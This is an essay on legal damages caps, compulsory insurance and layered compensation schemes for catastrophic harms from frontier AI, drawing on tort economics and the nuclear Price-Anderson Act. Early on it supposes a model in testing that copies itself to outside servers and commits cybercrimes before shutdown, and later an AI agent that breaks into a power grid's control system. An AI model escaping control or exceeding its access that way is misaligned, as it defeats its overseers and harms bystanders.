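# Damage caps and layered compensation for catastrophic AI harms

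## What a damages cap does to incentives and to victims

A damages cap is a legal limit on what a party must pay for harm it caused. Legislatures have set such limits for nuclear plants, oil tankers and doctors. Between 2024 and 2026, American lawmakers and scholars debated whether to set them for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The proposals respond to concern about catastrophic harm, for which AI bills often set the threshold at about 100 deaths or one billion dollars of damage, though a disaster could cost far more.

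Suppose a developer's model causes a loss of 100 billion dollars. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) describes the kind of accident people have in mind: a model still in testing copies itself to outside servers and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. The businesses and households harmed may never have dealt with the developer. The loss could fall on the developer, its insurers, other AI companies, taxpayers or the victims themselves. How a statute divides it determines what victims receive and affects how hard the developer tries to prevent the accident. A scheme can compensate victims well but do little to encourage prevention, or the reverse.

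### When a developer owes money, and to whom

Under the negligence rule, a party that causes harm pays only if it took less than due care, the level of care a court thinks it should have taken. Under strict liability, it pays whether or not it was careless. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School who developed much of the economic theory of these rules, describes negligence as the dominant rule in his survey *Liability for Accidents* (2005), and strict liability as mainly a rule for especially dangerous activities, such as the use of explosives. Courts generally also require the activity to be uncommon, a requirement Shavell rejects in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (2018). It is not obvious whether a court would consider frontier AI uncommon, since few companies train the models but many people use them.

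A judge applying strict liability needs to know who caused the harm and how large it was. Under negligence, the judge must also work out what the developer should have done, which is hard when the developer knows far more about its models than anyone else in the courtroom.

Victims who win receive compensatory damages, which are meant to match their losses, plus any punitive damages. Shavell finds one fairly general economic reason for punitive damages, which is that some injurers escape liability. If courts trace a certain kind of harm to its source only one time in four, total damages of four times the harm make the injurer's expected payment equal the harm.

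Unlike damages, a civil penalty goes to the state. A regulator or attorney general collects it for breach of a statute, often when no accident has happened. A bill may therefore cap penalties or damages without capping both. For example, a limit on penalties of a few million dollars per violation may leave victims' claims uncapped. A fine for skipping a safety test hurts a company that is still solvent, but a fine on top of a ruinous judgment has no further effect because the company has already lost everything it owns.

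### The developer's calculation

Let x be what a developer spends on care in a year, p(x) the probability of a catastrophe in that year, which falls as x rises, and L the loss if the catastrophe happens. Society does best when the developer chooses the x that minimises

x + p(x) · L.

At that point, one more dollar of care would cut the expected loss by one dollar. A strictly liable developer that can pay for all the harm it causes faces the same sum, so it chooses the same x.

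Now give the developer assets of A, and let a statute cap its liability at C. It can't pay more than A and need not pay more than C, so it minimises

x + p(x) · min(L, A, C),

where "min" picks out the smallest of the three amounts. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, uses this expression with harm and assets only, and a cap enters it in the same way. If A or C is smaller than L, each dollar of care saves the developer less than it saves everyone together, and the developer stops spending too soon. Shavell's survey reaches the same verdict on legal ceilings: they lead to too little care and too much of the dangerous activity.

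A party that cannot pay in full what it owes is "judgment-proof", and its assets act as a cap whatever the statute provides. Shavell (1986) worked out the consequences in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. An injurer with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 exactly as it would treat one of $30,000. It also has little reason to insure for the full $100,000, because 70% of the premium would cover $70,000 of liability it would never have had to pay. In Shavell's model, an injurer that cares only about average outcomes, and whose assets fall short of the harm, buys no liability insurance. This is the usual argument for making insurance compulsory. Trout points to field studies of environmental liability that found strong evidence of the judgment-proof effect.

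### Taking more care and doing less

A developer can lower risk by being more careful or by doing less of the risky activity. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, illustrated the difference with motorists. A driver who is liable only for negligence doesn't pay for the accidents that happen even when he drives carefully, so he drives too much. Strict liability makes him pay for those accidents too, so he drives less. Under negligence, taxi fares leave out the cost of the accidents that careful drivers still cause, so fares are too low and people take too many rides.

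A frontier developer's level of activity covers how many models it trains, how widely it releases them and whether it starts a given project at all. A deployment that would earn the developer $50 million a year but impose an expected loss of $100 million a year on other people should not go ahead. If the developer's expected liability is only $20 million a year, it will go ahead and clear $30 million. Safety regulation does not solve this problem, as Shavell noted in 1986, because a company that obeys every rule still pays nothing for the expected losses that remain.

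When the victims are customers, the market gives a company some of the same incentive to prevent harm that liability does, because people pay less for a product they know is dangerous. Strangers can't put this pressure on the company, and the accidents that most worry legislators would largely harm strangers.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer's model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a 100 billion dollar loss, so the expected loss is 100 million dollars a year. A safety measure that costs 30 million a year would halve the risk, which would cut the expected loss by 50 million and leave society 20 million better off each year. Whether a strictly liable developer buys the measure depends on how much of the loss it would have to pay.

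| Arrangement | Loss the developer pays for, directly or through premiums | Its yearly saving from the measure | Does it spend the 30 million? | Victims receive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No cap, assets over 100 billion | 100 billion | 50 million | Yes | 100 billion |
| No cap, assets of 20 billion | 20 billion | 10 million | No | 20 billion |
| Cap of 15 billion | 15 billion | 7.5 million | No | 15 billion |
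| No cap, compulsory insurance up to 80 billion, premium follows risk | 80 billion | 40 million | Yes | 80 billion |

The break-even point is a liability of 60 billion dollars, since the measure removes a yearly risk of 1 in 2,000 and one two-thousandth of 60 billion is 30 million. Any lower cap stops the purchase. The 15 billion dollar cap makes little difference to the developer with 20 billion in assets, because it cuts 2.5 million from a saving that was already too small to justify the measure. But the same cap would stop a company worth several hundred billion from buying a measure it would otherwise have bought. A statutory cap therefore weakens incentives most at the richest companies. Using 2025 figures, Trout thought the largest technology firms could absorb even a 20 billion dollar liability.

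The insurance case follows the rule in Shavell's 2005 model, under which assets and cover together must reach the required sum. The developer has 20 billion, so it buys about 60 billion of cover, at a fair premium of about 60 million a year. If it adopts the measure, its premium falls by 30 million and the expected loss of its own assets falls by 10 million. (Cover of 80 billion on top of its assets would lift the saving to the full 50 million.)

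That result requires an insurer that can observe the measure and will charge less for it. If the insurer can't tell whether the measure is in place, the premium doesn't change and the developer saves slightly under 10 million by adopting the measure. That is a little less than it would save without insurance, because the premium has already used up some of the money it could lose. If the insurance covered the whole 100 billion, the developer would save nothing. Moral hazard is the economists' term for this weaker incentive to prevent a loss that someone else will pay for. For judgment-proof companies, Shavell shows that a well-set insurance requirement works better than a minimum-asset requirement if insurers can observe care. If they can't, the asset requirement may work better, because it leaves the company's own money exposed.

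A negligence rule would lower the break-even point from 60 billion to 30 billion if the court treated the measure as part of due care. A developer that buys the measure spends 30 million a year and faces no liability for an accident, while one that skips it faces an expected liability of one thousandth of whatever it has at stake. This fits Shavell's finding that the judgment-proof problem is milder under negligence. However, the developer with 20 billion at stake would still skip the measure, and victims would get nothing from a developer that bought it but had an accident anyway.

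The example assumes the odds are known, but nobody has a reliable figure for the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe or for how far a given precaution reduces it. It also assumes that victims can prove the whole loss and trace it to the developer. Claims that fail in court reduce what the developer pays, as a lower cap would.

It also assumes that the company weighs only its present assets against average outcomes. But a company that goes bankrupt loses its future profits too. Trout draws on a model by Evans and Gilpatric in which this "survival motive" can raise care above the efficient level if accidents are the main threat to the company. If poor profits are the main threat, the company takes even less care than its limited assets alone would predict. Trout describes frontier AI as an existential race for market share, which suggests the second case, though that description is a judgment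 about the industry, not a measurement. Managers' psychology probably also reduces care. People often round very small probabilities down to zero, and an executive who expects to stay a few years has little personal reason to think about a 1 in 1,000 event, but would find a yearly premium harder to ignore.

The supply of insurance is also limited. Trout, who works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, estimates that any one company can buy at most about 20 billion dollars of commercial cover, a third of what the developer in the example needs.

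### Arguments over caps

The most common argument for caps is that they make liability easier to insure. Insurers dislike open-ended exposure, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a blueprint for AI insurance, lists legal changes that would help, including placing liability on one party alone and limiting or barring punitive damages. The paper notes that scholars disagree about whether limiting punitive damages is wise. Gabriel Weil, a legal scholar, wants to expand them so that, after a near miss, a developer pays for the catastrophe it risked. His proposal follows from the model, because a court can charge a company for the risk while it has money, even if the company couldn't pay for the disaster itself.

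Insurability is a weaker argument for capping the developer's liability than it first appears, because an insurance policy already limits what the insurer pays, however much the developer owes. The cap protects the developer's own money above the policy limit, so the better arguments for it concern the developer and its investors.

One argument for a cap is that it makes costs predictable. A company that knows the most it can lose can plan and borrow against that figure. Shavell's survey gives this argument some theoretical support. When injurers dislike risk and cannot insure against it, the best level of liability is less than the full harm. This reasoning no longer applies once they can insure, so it is strongest for losses too large for the insurance market. Even for those losses its force is limited, because large firms tend to dislike risk much less than individuals do.

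Supporters of caps also want to encourage investment in a useful technology. Much of the benefit of a good model goes to people who never pay its developer, so a developer that had to pay for all the harm from its accidents might build too little. That could justify public support. But a cap is an odd form of support because it gives more to developers whose models are more dangerous. In the example, a 15 billion dollar cap relieves a fully solvent developer of 85 million dollars a year in expected liability. If the developer halves its risk, the relief halves too, and a developer whose models posed no catastrophic risk would get none.

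Critics of caps object to this hidden subsidy, which appears in no budget and which the accident's victims pay for. With a $15 billion cap and no other source of money, victims of a $100 billion loss go without $85 billion. They may not receive all of the $15 billion either. Shavell cites a 2002 survey of the American tort system in which victims received only 42% of what defendants paid, with lawyers and others taking the rest, although a purpose-built claims scheme might do better. The state would probably step in. As Trout observes, governments cannot credibly promise to refuse relief after a major disaster, and companies that expect a rescue have one more reason to take less care.

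### Splitting a loss into layers

Since no ordinary payer can cover 100 billion dollars, some schemes divide a loss into layers. Each layer covers the part of the loss between two dollar amounts and has its own payer. The first layer is the retention, which the responsible company or its own insurer must pay. An industry pool may cover the next layer. All the companies in an industry contribute to the pool, before or after an accident, to pay for harm caused by any one of them. A public backstop may cover the layer above that, with government money promised for losses beyond what companies and insurers must pay. Money for a layer can also come from other sources, such as the catastrophe bonds included in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, which pass part of an insurer's risk to investors.

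A scheme might have a $15 billion retention, a pool of five equal members who pay after an accident, and a backstop that ends at $80 billion. The safety measure from the earlier example would still produce a benefit of $50 million a year, but several parties would share it.

| Layer | Who pays | Amount | Yearly benefit from the measure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First 15 billion | The developer or its insurer | 15 billion | 7.5 million |
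| 15 to 40 billion | Industry pool | 25 billion | 12.5 million |
| 40 to 80 billion | Public backstop | 40 billion | 20 million |
| 80 to 100 billion | Victims | 20 billion | 10 million |

The developer pays one fifth of the pool's layer, so it gets 2.5 million of the measure's benefit from that layer. This brings its total saving to 10 million, which is not enough for it to buy the measure. Victims receive 80 billion, the same as under compulsory insurance with a risk-based premium, but under that insurance the developer would have bought the measure.

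How much the layers weaken a developer's incentive to prevent harm depends on its assets. A developer with 20 billion in assets would save 10 million by adopting the measure with or without the scheme, so the scheme gives victims 60 billion more without changing the developer's incentive. For a developer that could have paid the whole 100 billion, the scheme reduces the saving from 50 million to 10 million. The other four members of the pool together gain 10 million a year if the developer adopts the measure, so they have some reason to press for it, provided they can find out what their competitor is doing.

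Risk-based charges could restore much of the lost incentive. If the pool and the state charged the developer each year for what they expected its accidents to cost their layers, and lowered the charge when it adopted the measure, its saving would rise to 40 million and it would buy the measure. Governments have found this hard. According to Trout, the American programmes for terrorism and nuclear accidents charge essentially flat rates, though both attracted more private insurance.

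## The Price-Anderson Act: a capped, layered scheme for nuclear accidents

The Price-Anderson Act, a 1957 US law, requires each nuclear reactor owner to carry private insurance, makes all the owners share losses above that coverage, and caps what the whole industry can owe for one accident. Several AI proposals borrow from this layered scheme.

### The bargain of 1957

In 1954 Congress allowed private companies to own and run reactors, but few wanted to take the risk. A 1957 study by Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated that the worst accident would kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion of property damage. Insurers had no history of nuclear accidents to base premiums on, and only a handful of reactors to spread losses across. No other American industry had ever been able to buy more than $15 million of cover, according to *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues,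 2021), a report for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors. In 1956 insurers formed a pool, in which each took a share of every policy, and raised the figure to $60 million, less than 1 percent of the property damage in Brookhaven's estimate.

A reactor maker earned only the price of its equipment, but a lawsuit after a large accident could bankrupt it. Power companies and reactor makers both told Congress that they would probably stay out of the nuclear industry unless the law limited their liability.

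Under the compromise, private insurance would pay the first $60 million of damage to the public and the federal government would pay the next $500 million. Nobody would owe anything above $560 million. If Brookhaven's worst case had happened, victims would have received about 8 cents for each dollar of property they lost, and the reactor's owner would have paid only its insurance premiums.

### From public money to an industry pool

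Congress meant the federal layer to shrink. From 1965, each dollar of private insurance above the original $60 million replaced a dollar of public money. In 1975 Congress added a second source, the retrospective premium. If an accident at any site used up that site's insurance, every owner of a large reactor would owe up to $5 million for each one it owned. In November 1982 the commission licensed the eightieth large reactor, which brought the total available from these premiums to $400 million. Private insurance had grown to $160 million, so the two together reached $560 million and replaced the federal layer for large reactors.

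By 1982, Congress had moved the cost of the $560 million from taxpayers to the industry, but inflation had cut the sum's value to victims by about 70 percent. According to Arceneaux and colleagues, $560 million was worth about $5 billion in 2019 dollars in 1957 and only $1.48 billion in 1982.

The 1988 amendments raised the retrospective premium to $63 million per reactor, which brought the total to $7.34 billion, and required the NRC to adjust the premium for inflation at least every five years. The adjustment has worked as intended. In 2019 dollars, the maximum premium was $136 million in 1988 and $131 million three decades later. But the total also depends on how many reactors are in the pool, and the number operating in the country fell from 110 in 1996 to 94 in 2020.

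Private insurance coverage has not kept up with inflation. The $60 million policy of 1957 was worth $546 million in 2019 dollars, but insurers offered only $450 million in 2019. Nearly all the real growth in the scheme has come from reactor owners' promises to pay for one another's accidents.

Congress has to renew the Act periodically so that it covers new reactors. In a draft, Arceneaux and colleagues recommended a ten-year extension, partly so that lawmakers could review the Act once new reactor designs had arrived. The industry wanted a longer extension, and the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Long-term Extension of Price-Anderson Needed to Advance Clean Energy Tech* argued that investors in those designs needed certainty about liability. In 2024 Congress extended the Act by 40 years, to the end of 2065.

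### What each owner would owe today

The current amounts appear in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, which gives figures for July 2025.

| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Site insurance | Private insurers, under a policy the site's owner buys | $500 million |
| Retrospective premiums | Owners of all 95 reactors in the pool, about $158 million per reactor | About $15 billion |
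| Surcharge of up to 5 percent, if the money runs short | The same owners, about $7.9 million per reactor | About $750 million |
| Anything above roughly $16.3 billion | Whoever Congress chooses | No fixed amount |

One of the 95 is a closed reactor at San Onofre in California that still takes part. In 2020 the total was $13.4 billion, more than the private money available in the next ten highest countries combined. At the time, China's scheme made $48 million available.

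Victims might wait years for full payment. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) notes that an owner pays at most $24.7 million per reactor in any one year. If an accident required the full amount, the payments would take nearly seven years, at about $2.3 billion a year from the whole industry. The yearly limit exists because a sudden bill could bankrupt some owners. Arceneaux and colleagues examined a selection of power companies' accounts and concluded that the companies could afford between $20 million and $50 million per reactor each year, and that above $50 million the smaller companies and those with several reactors might struggle.

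If a company that owns a single reactor causes a $50 billion accident, its insurer pays the first $500 million. The company then owes its own retrospective premium and surcharge, about $166 million, or one third of 1 percent of the loss. A company on the other side of the country that owns one reactor with a spotless safety record owes the same amount. An owner of twenty reactors would owe about $3.3 billion, whether the accident happened at one of its own plants or at someone else's. The second layer therefore compensates victims fairly well but does almost nothing to reward an individual owner for being careful.

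In 1975 Congress undertook to take "whatever action is deemed necessary and appropriate" if damage exceeded the cap, and in 1988 it described the aim as "full and prompt compensation". The President must send Congress an estimate of the damage, a compensation plan and suggestions for funding it. But Congress has set no money aside, and a future Congress could vote for less than the full amount. A severe accident might well require Congress to decide. Arceneaux and colleagues collected the worst accidents that plant owners had modelled when renewing their licences, and the estimated economic losses outside the plant ranged from $6.05 billion to $56.8 billion.

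Once a court finds that claims may exceed the cap, the Act also bars insurers and owners from paying out more than 15 percent of the fund without the court's approval, which normally requires a plan for dividing the rest. The plan must set aside money for illnesses, such as cancers, that may not appear for decades.

The government still covers some of the liability for small reactors. A reactor under 100 megawatts stays out of the retrospective pool and carries at most $74 million of insurance. The government pays claims above that up to the original $560 million, which Congress has never adjusted for inflation. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of a NuScale plant whose six 77-megawatt reactors could share a single $74 million policy. These rules may change, because the NRC's planned rule for licensing microreactors would amend the regulations that set nuclear liability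 cover, along with many others, according to the Health Physics Society's *NRC Proposed Rules and HPS Section Assignments* (2026).

### Who can be sued, and what victims must prove

The insurance at a reactor site covers anyone legally liable for an accident there, except the federal government. If a defective pump causes an accident and victims successfully sue its manufacturer, the reactor owner's policy and the industry pool pay. Lawyers call this economic channelling, and it leaves state liability law in place. Other countries usually apply exclusive channelling, which bars claims against everyone except the operator.

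Because Price-Anderson cover extends to contractors as well as plant owners, victims can know that somebody can pay without first working out which of a dozen contractors was to blame. After Three Mile Island, for example, the cover included the plant's owners and every company that had designed, maintained or supplied parts of the plant. The cover also removes nearly all of suppliers' financial risk from harming the public. This takes away one reason to build safe equipment, though suppliers still have their reputations and their contracts with power companies to protect.

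Congress made claims easier in 1966 by requiring defendants to waive certain defences. After an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", defendants cannot argue that they took due care, that the victim was partly at fault or, within limits, that the claim came too late. Victims need to prove only their injury or damage, the amount of their loss and that the release of radioactive material caused it. This amounts to strict liability, but it applies only if the Nuclear Regulatory Commission finds that the accident caused substantial radiation and substantial damage outside the site. In 1980 the commission decided that the Three Mile Island accident did not qualify.

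Without that declaration, state law governs the claim unless it conflicts with the Act, and how careful the defendants were can become an issue. Most federal courts have used the government's radiation dose limits as the standard of care, so a plant that stayed within them has not breached its duty. Plaintiffs have generally wanted stricter standards.

Causation is hard to prove even with the waiver. Cancer is common, and victims can seldom prove what caused a tumour that appears 20 years after an accident. Arceneaux and colleagues describe a Texas case in which workers proved their exposure to radiation but lost because they could not rule out other causes. In 1990, a presidential commission proposed paying victims partial compensation in proportion to the probability that radiation had caused their illness. Congress held hearings but took no further action. Many victims of long-delayed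 illnesses could therefore go unpaid even if the fund were full.

The law on punitive damages is unsettled. The Supreme Court held in 1984, in a case outside the Act, that federal regulation of nuclear safety did not rule them out. Four years later Congress barred them against anyone "on behalf of whom the United States is obligated to make payments". A federal appeals court in the Three Mile Island litigation read this as barring only punitive damages paid with federal money, so plaintiffs could still seek them from the insurance and the industry pool. A trial court in Colorado had taken the wider view that nobody with a federal indemnity agreement could owe them. Because the cap is fixed, the appeals court's reading means that a punitive award to one victim may use up money that another needs for medical bills. That court suggested that judges put compensation first.

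### Duke Power and Three Mile Island

The Supreme Court upheld the cap without dissent in *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978). People living near two planned plants in the Carolinas had challenged it, and a trial judge had struck it down, partly on the ground that it would encourage carelessness. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that Congress could rationally limit liability to get private companies to build nuclear plants, and that the $560 million figure was acceptable.

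The Court rejected the worry about carelessness because the cap did not weaken the licensing process, where the government examined safety, and because a utility would itself be among the biggest losers in a serious accident. It also thought the Act gave the public a fair exchange. Victims gave up an unlimited claim against a company that might be bankrupt, and received a fund, a waiver of defences and Congress's promise to consider doing more. The Court was in effect using the judgment-proof problem to argue for a cap, which is a good argument so long as the fund is larger than what the company could have paid anyway.

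Nine months after the decision, in March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Insurers had $140 million available for the site. By the time the governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave the area, insurance adjusters were ready to advance them money for living expenses. The adjusters asked families to return any money they didn't spend, and got several thousand dollars back. The insurers also reimbursed more than 600 people and families for lost wages, and later settled a class action over residents' economic losses.

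The last lawsuit ended in 2003. Over 24 years the insurers had paid about $71 million, with $42 million going to claims and $29 million to expenses. Claimants received at most about 59 percent of the total, since some will have had lawyers to pay. That is better than the 42 percent in the general survey of tort cases that Shavell cites.

The accident confirmed what the Supreme Court had said about the utility's own losses. Cleaning up the damaged reactor cost about $973 million, nearly 14 times what the insurers paid for harm to the public, and the owner also lost a new reactor. The commission then began requiring on-site property insurance, now at least $1.06 billion per site, because it feared that an owner might be unable to afford a cleanup. Losses this large give a nuclear operator a strong private reason to avoid a meltdown, whatever the liability cap is. Many other dangerous activities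 do not destroy the owner's property when they go wrong, so capping liability for them would remove a much larger share of the incentive to prevent accidents.

Three Mile Island tested only the first layer of the scheme, and the payments used about half of it. No accident has ever triggered the retrospective premiums, so nobody knows how smoothly 95 payments would arrive or how many owners would contest them. If some owners default, the insurance pool will advance up to $30 million for one accident, less than one fifth of a single reactor's share.

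### How large is the subsidy?

Several economists have tried to measure the hidden subsidy that the cap gives reactor owners. Its size is the expected yearly loss above the cap, or what an insurer would charge to cover that loss. Published estimates differ by a factor of about 100.

In 1990, the economists Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell tried to infer the size of the subsidy from the premiums that owners paid for the private layer. Those premiums partly reflect how likely insurers think accidents are. With assumptions about how quickly the odds fall as losses grow, they can be used to estimate the price of coverage that nobody sells. Dubin and Rothwell put the subsidy at about $60 million per reactor per year before 1982, and about $22 million after the 1988 amendments raised the cap. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes revised the calculation in 1998 and got about $2.3 million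 for the later period. In 2008, the Congressional Budget Office drew on the earlier academic work to estimate the subsidy at about $600,000, less than 1 percent of the cost of producing electricity at a new plant.

Changes in the law account for some of the range, since a higher cap leaves less damage uncovered. But the drop from $22 million to $2.3 million comes entirely from how the economists extended a price for small accidents to large ones that have never happened in the United States, because both figures apply to the same cap.

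The average yearly premium at a site with one reactor is about $1.1 million for $500 million of cover, or 0.22 percent. A higher layer should cost less per dollar of cover, because it pays only when a loss exceeds the lower layers. The premium for the layer between today's cap of $16.3 billion and the worst modelled loss of $56.8 billion should therefore be below $89 million per reactor per year, which is what the full 0.22 percent rate would cost.

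Engineering estimates offer another way to calculate the expected loss above the cap. Arceneaux and colleagues put the probability of an accident that damages a reactor core at 0.05 over ten years. If that refers to the whole fleet of 94, the chance for one reactor is about 1 in 19,000 a year. If every such accident caused the $56.8 billion loss, the expected loss above the cap would be about $2.2 million per reactor per year. If only one in ten did, it would be about $220,000. But all of these figures assume that the worst modelled loss is the worst possible one, and Arceneaux and colleagues put the damage from Fukushima at over $200 billion. If one core accident in ten caused $200 billion in damage, the expected loss above the cap would be about $1 million per reactor per year.

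Given the engineering numbers, the lower estimates seem more plausible as measures of expected loss, though they assume the industry's risk models are roughly right about events outside its experience. The premium-based ceiling is high partly because insurers charge extra for risks they cannot measure. An insurer asked to cover the top layer today would probably charge extra too, so the cap may save owners much more than the expected loss.

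### Did insurers and peer inspectors make reactors safer?

Some supporters of insurance as a form of regulation cite nuclear power as a success. They are right only if insurers reduce the risk of accidents more than their coverage increases it, which Trout calls a net regulatory effect.

American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that writes all the liability policies, adjusts its prices to risk. It considers a reactor's type, size, location and containment, and gives credits or adds charges for its operating history. Trout describes nuclear insurance rates as essentially flat, which fits the second layer better. The annual charge for that layer in 2019 was $30,000 for every reactor, to cover administration and the risk of defaults.

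First-layer premiums are probably too small to change owners' behavior much. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that sells power at $40 per megawatt-hour earns about $960,000 a day, so doubling the average premium would cost its owner a little more than one day's revenue. About three quarters of each premium also goes into a reserve, and the refund after ten years depends on the claims record of the whole industry, not of the individual plant. Premiums rose only modestly after Three Mile Island, and Fukushima did not affect them, according to Arceneaux and colleagues, much of whose account came from the insurance pool itself. Premiums also depend more on a plant's size and location, which the owner cannot change once the plant is running, than on its operating history.

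Peer inspection is the better candidate. In 1979, within months of Three Mile Island, the power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Its teams, which include staff from other utilities, visit and grade each plant about every two years. Chief executives learn how their plants compare with others. The grades also go to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer owned by the power companies, which can use them when setting premiums. The mutual has a good deal to lose from a badly run plant because it insures the plants themselves and, in 2019, had also taken on 27 percent of the liability pool's risk.

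The companies seem to have started these inspections mainly because of a meltdown and the prospect that the government would respond by shutting plants or taking closer control of them. The industry pool also gives owners a reason to support the inspections, since an accident at another company's plant could now cost them $166 million for each reactor they own. But retrospective premiums had existed for four years before the institute was founded, and at $5 million per reactor they had not led the companies to inspect one another.

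In the decades that followed, American reactors ran more reliably and had fewer emergency shutdowns. Over the same period, the NRC tightened its rules on operator training, control rooms and emergency planning, and stationed its own inspectors at the plants. It added further requirements after the attacks of September 2001 and after Fukushima. Every reactor was subject to the regulator, the insurers and the institute at once, so there are no uninsured or uninspected plants for comparison. The insurance pool also counts a plant's regulatory performance when it sets the premium, which means the premium partly reflects the NRC's judgment. Outsiders cannot check whether plants that the institute graded badly improved faster than plants that only the NRC had criticised, because the institute keeps its grades confidential.

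## A proposal for capped, insured liability resting on the AI developer alone

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposed that lawmakers make frontier AI developers strictly liable, up to a cap, for a narrow class of catastrophes. Developers would have to insure that liability, and victims could not sue anyone else. The scheme would be similar to the nuclear industry's, but lawmakers would set it up before the first AI disaster, whereas the nuclear industry created its inspection institute only after a meltdown.

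### Which events would count

Trout calls these catastrophes Critical AI Occurrences, meaning events that "cause or easily could have caused catastrophic losses". A statute might define them by the size of the loss, the kind of technical failure, the kind of threat (such as a biological weapon) or the target (such as a power grid). Being careful would not protect a developer from liability for such an event, and neither would most arguments about the victim's conduct. The developer could still argue that the victim had wrongfully caused the harm or failed to limit the damage.

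The words "easily could have caused" extend the proposal to near misses. Suppose an AI agent breaks into the control system of a regional power grid and an engineer cuts it off after an hour. The damage is $40 million, but a day's delay might have made it $40 billion. The developer would be strictly liable for the $40 million. It would not have to pay for the disaster that didn't happen, though it might under Weil's proposal for punitive damages.

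Trout does not explain why near misses should count. One good reason is that they happen more often than disasters, so covering them would give insurers some experience of claims. Another is that an insurer that has just paid for a near miss has reason to investigate and raise the premium while the developer is still solvent. American nuclear law is narrower, since it waives defences only after substantial damage outside the plant, and Three Mile Island did not qualify.

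The word "easily" is hard to apply because someone has to decide what would have happened if the engineer had been away. If courts decide, the parties could spend years arguing over which liability rule applies, and strict liability would lose much of its simplicity. A regulator with published criteria would be quicker, but Trout leaves open who would decide.

### Compulsory insurance and a very high cap

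Trout gives several reasons for making insurance compulsory, starting with the judgment-proof problem. He also thinks the most successful developers are likely to be those that most underestimate the risks, and a yearly premium would force them to take a remote danger into account. A mandate stops the safest companies from leaving the insurance pool, which would leave insurers with only the riskiest ones. Trout also expects insurers to inspect developers, pay for safety research and lobby for stricter regulation. All of these benefits depend on the liability rule. Weil and Arnold (2025) told a California working group on frontier models that insurance alone is unlikely to make companies bear the costs they impose on others.

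A liability cap usually weakens a developer's incentive to take care. Trout argues that bankruptcy already limits what a developer can pay, so a cap set well above that limit does not weaken the incentive further. In the formula min(L, A, C), the cap C has no effect when it exceeds the developer's assets A. Compulsory insurance then provides money that victims could not otherwise have recovered.

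This reasoning suits a start-up better than a very large company. In his 2025 analysis of insurance, Trout noted that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars and a stock market value in the trillions. A cap well above what Alphabet could pay would hardly limit what it pays, and a lower one would reduce its incentive to take care. Insurance could not cover all losses up to such a cap, since Trout puts the most that any company can buy at about $20 billion. Victims would depend on the developer's own assets for losses between the insurance limit and the cap.

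Trout suggests that a cap much greater than, say, $200 billion would probably not make developers more careful and would simply lead them to do less. The simple model of care does not support this as a general rule. Suppose a developer starts with a yearly chance p of a very large loss, and every h dollars of yearly spending halves that chance. If the developer has C dollars at stake, its best level of spending is

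x = h · log₂(p · C · ln 2 / h).

Doubling C always adds h to this amount. If p is 1 in 1,000 and h is $30 million, a developer with $200 billion at stake should spend about $66 million a year, which cuts the chance to roughly 1 in 4,600. With $400 billion at stake, it should spend about $96 million, which cuts the chance to roughly 1 in 9,200. Economists would call this spending inelastic because it rises by less than half when the stake doubles, but the extra $30 million still halves the risk.

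Trout would be right if developers had already taken every precaution that works, because they could then respond to more liability only by training or releasing fewer models. But his own 2025 article describes AI safety as a young field with promising research that companies underfund, which suggests that more spending would still improve safety.

Many developers, such as one with $100 billion, would take the same care and keep the same level of activity under a $200 billion cap as under a $400 billion cap because, as Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* points out, a bankrupt company has nothing more to lose. The higher cap matters only to companies that could pay more than $200 billion, and reducing their activity may be an improvement, because some projects impose more expected harm than they are worth. Trout replies that AI also benefits people who never pay for it, which is a reason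 to keep premiums affordable. He offers no data on how safety spending responds to liability, so the $200 billion figure is best read as a guess.

### Making the developer the only defendant

Under exclusive channelling, victims of a Critical AI Occurrence could sue only the developer. Without it, victims of a blackout caused by an AI agent might sue the model's developer, the software company that built the agent, the cloud company that ran it and the utility that installed it. Each would blame the others, and victims would have to pay experts to work out who was responsible. With a single defendant, they would need to show only that the developer's model caused their loss.

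Channelling also lets insurers offer more cover. Suppose an insurer is willing to lose at most $1 billion on any one event. If it insures ten companies that victims could sue over the same event, it can sell each of them only $100 million of cover. If only the developer can be liable, the insurer can sell it the full $1 billion. This matters in AI because many businesses depend on the same few models. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, three providers account for more than 80 percent of deployments. It advises insurers to exclude losses that start with a failure at a model provider, so a deployer (a company that uses someone else's model in its business) may have no cover for those losses.

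Trout also argues that developers can usually reduce the risk most cheaply. He cites economic studies which find that the operator's role shrinks as a system becomes more autonomous, or as the developer comes to know much more about it than the operator does. Both conditions seem likely for a frontier model that acts on its own. Still, the 2025 article leaves this question open. It analyzes only accidents that the injurer alone can prevent, so its conclusions about insurance offer little evidence of what deployers and users would do if the law freed them from liability.

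If only the developer were liable, deployers, other companies and users would have less reason to be careful. Deployers decide what a model may control and how closely people watch it. Other companies fine-tune models (train them further), which can weaken the developer's safeguards. Users can ignore warnings or set out to cause harm. Read literally, the proposal would even protect a terrorist from a victim's lawsuit, so a statute would need at least an exception for deliberate attacks.

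Unlike this proposal, American nuclear law lets victims sue suppliers, though the reactor owners' insurance pays. A similar rule for AI would help victims who could prove a case only against the deployer. It would not make deployers much more careful, because the developer's insurance would pay for the deployers' mistakes.

### When a deployer removes a safeguard

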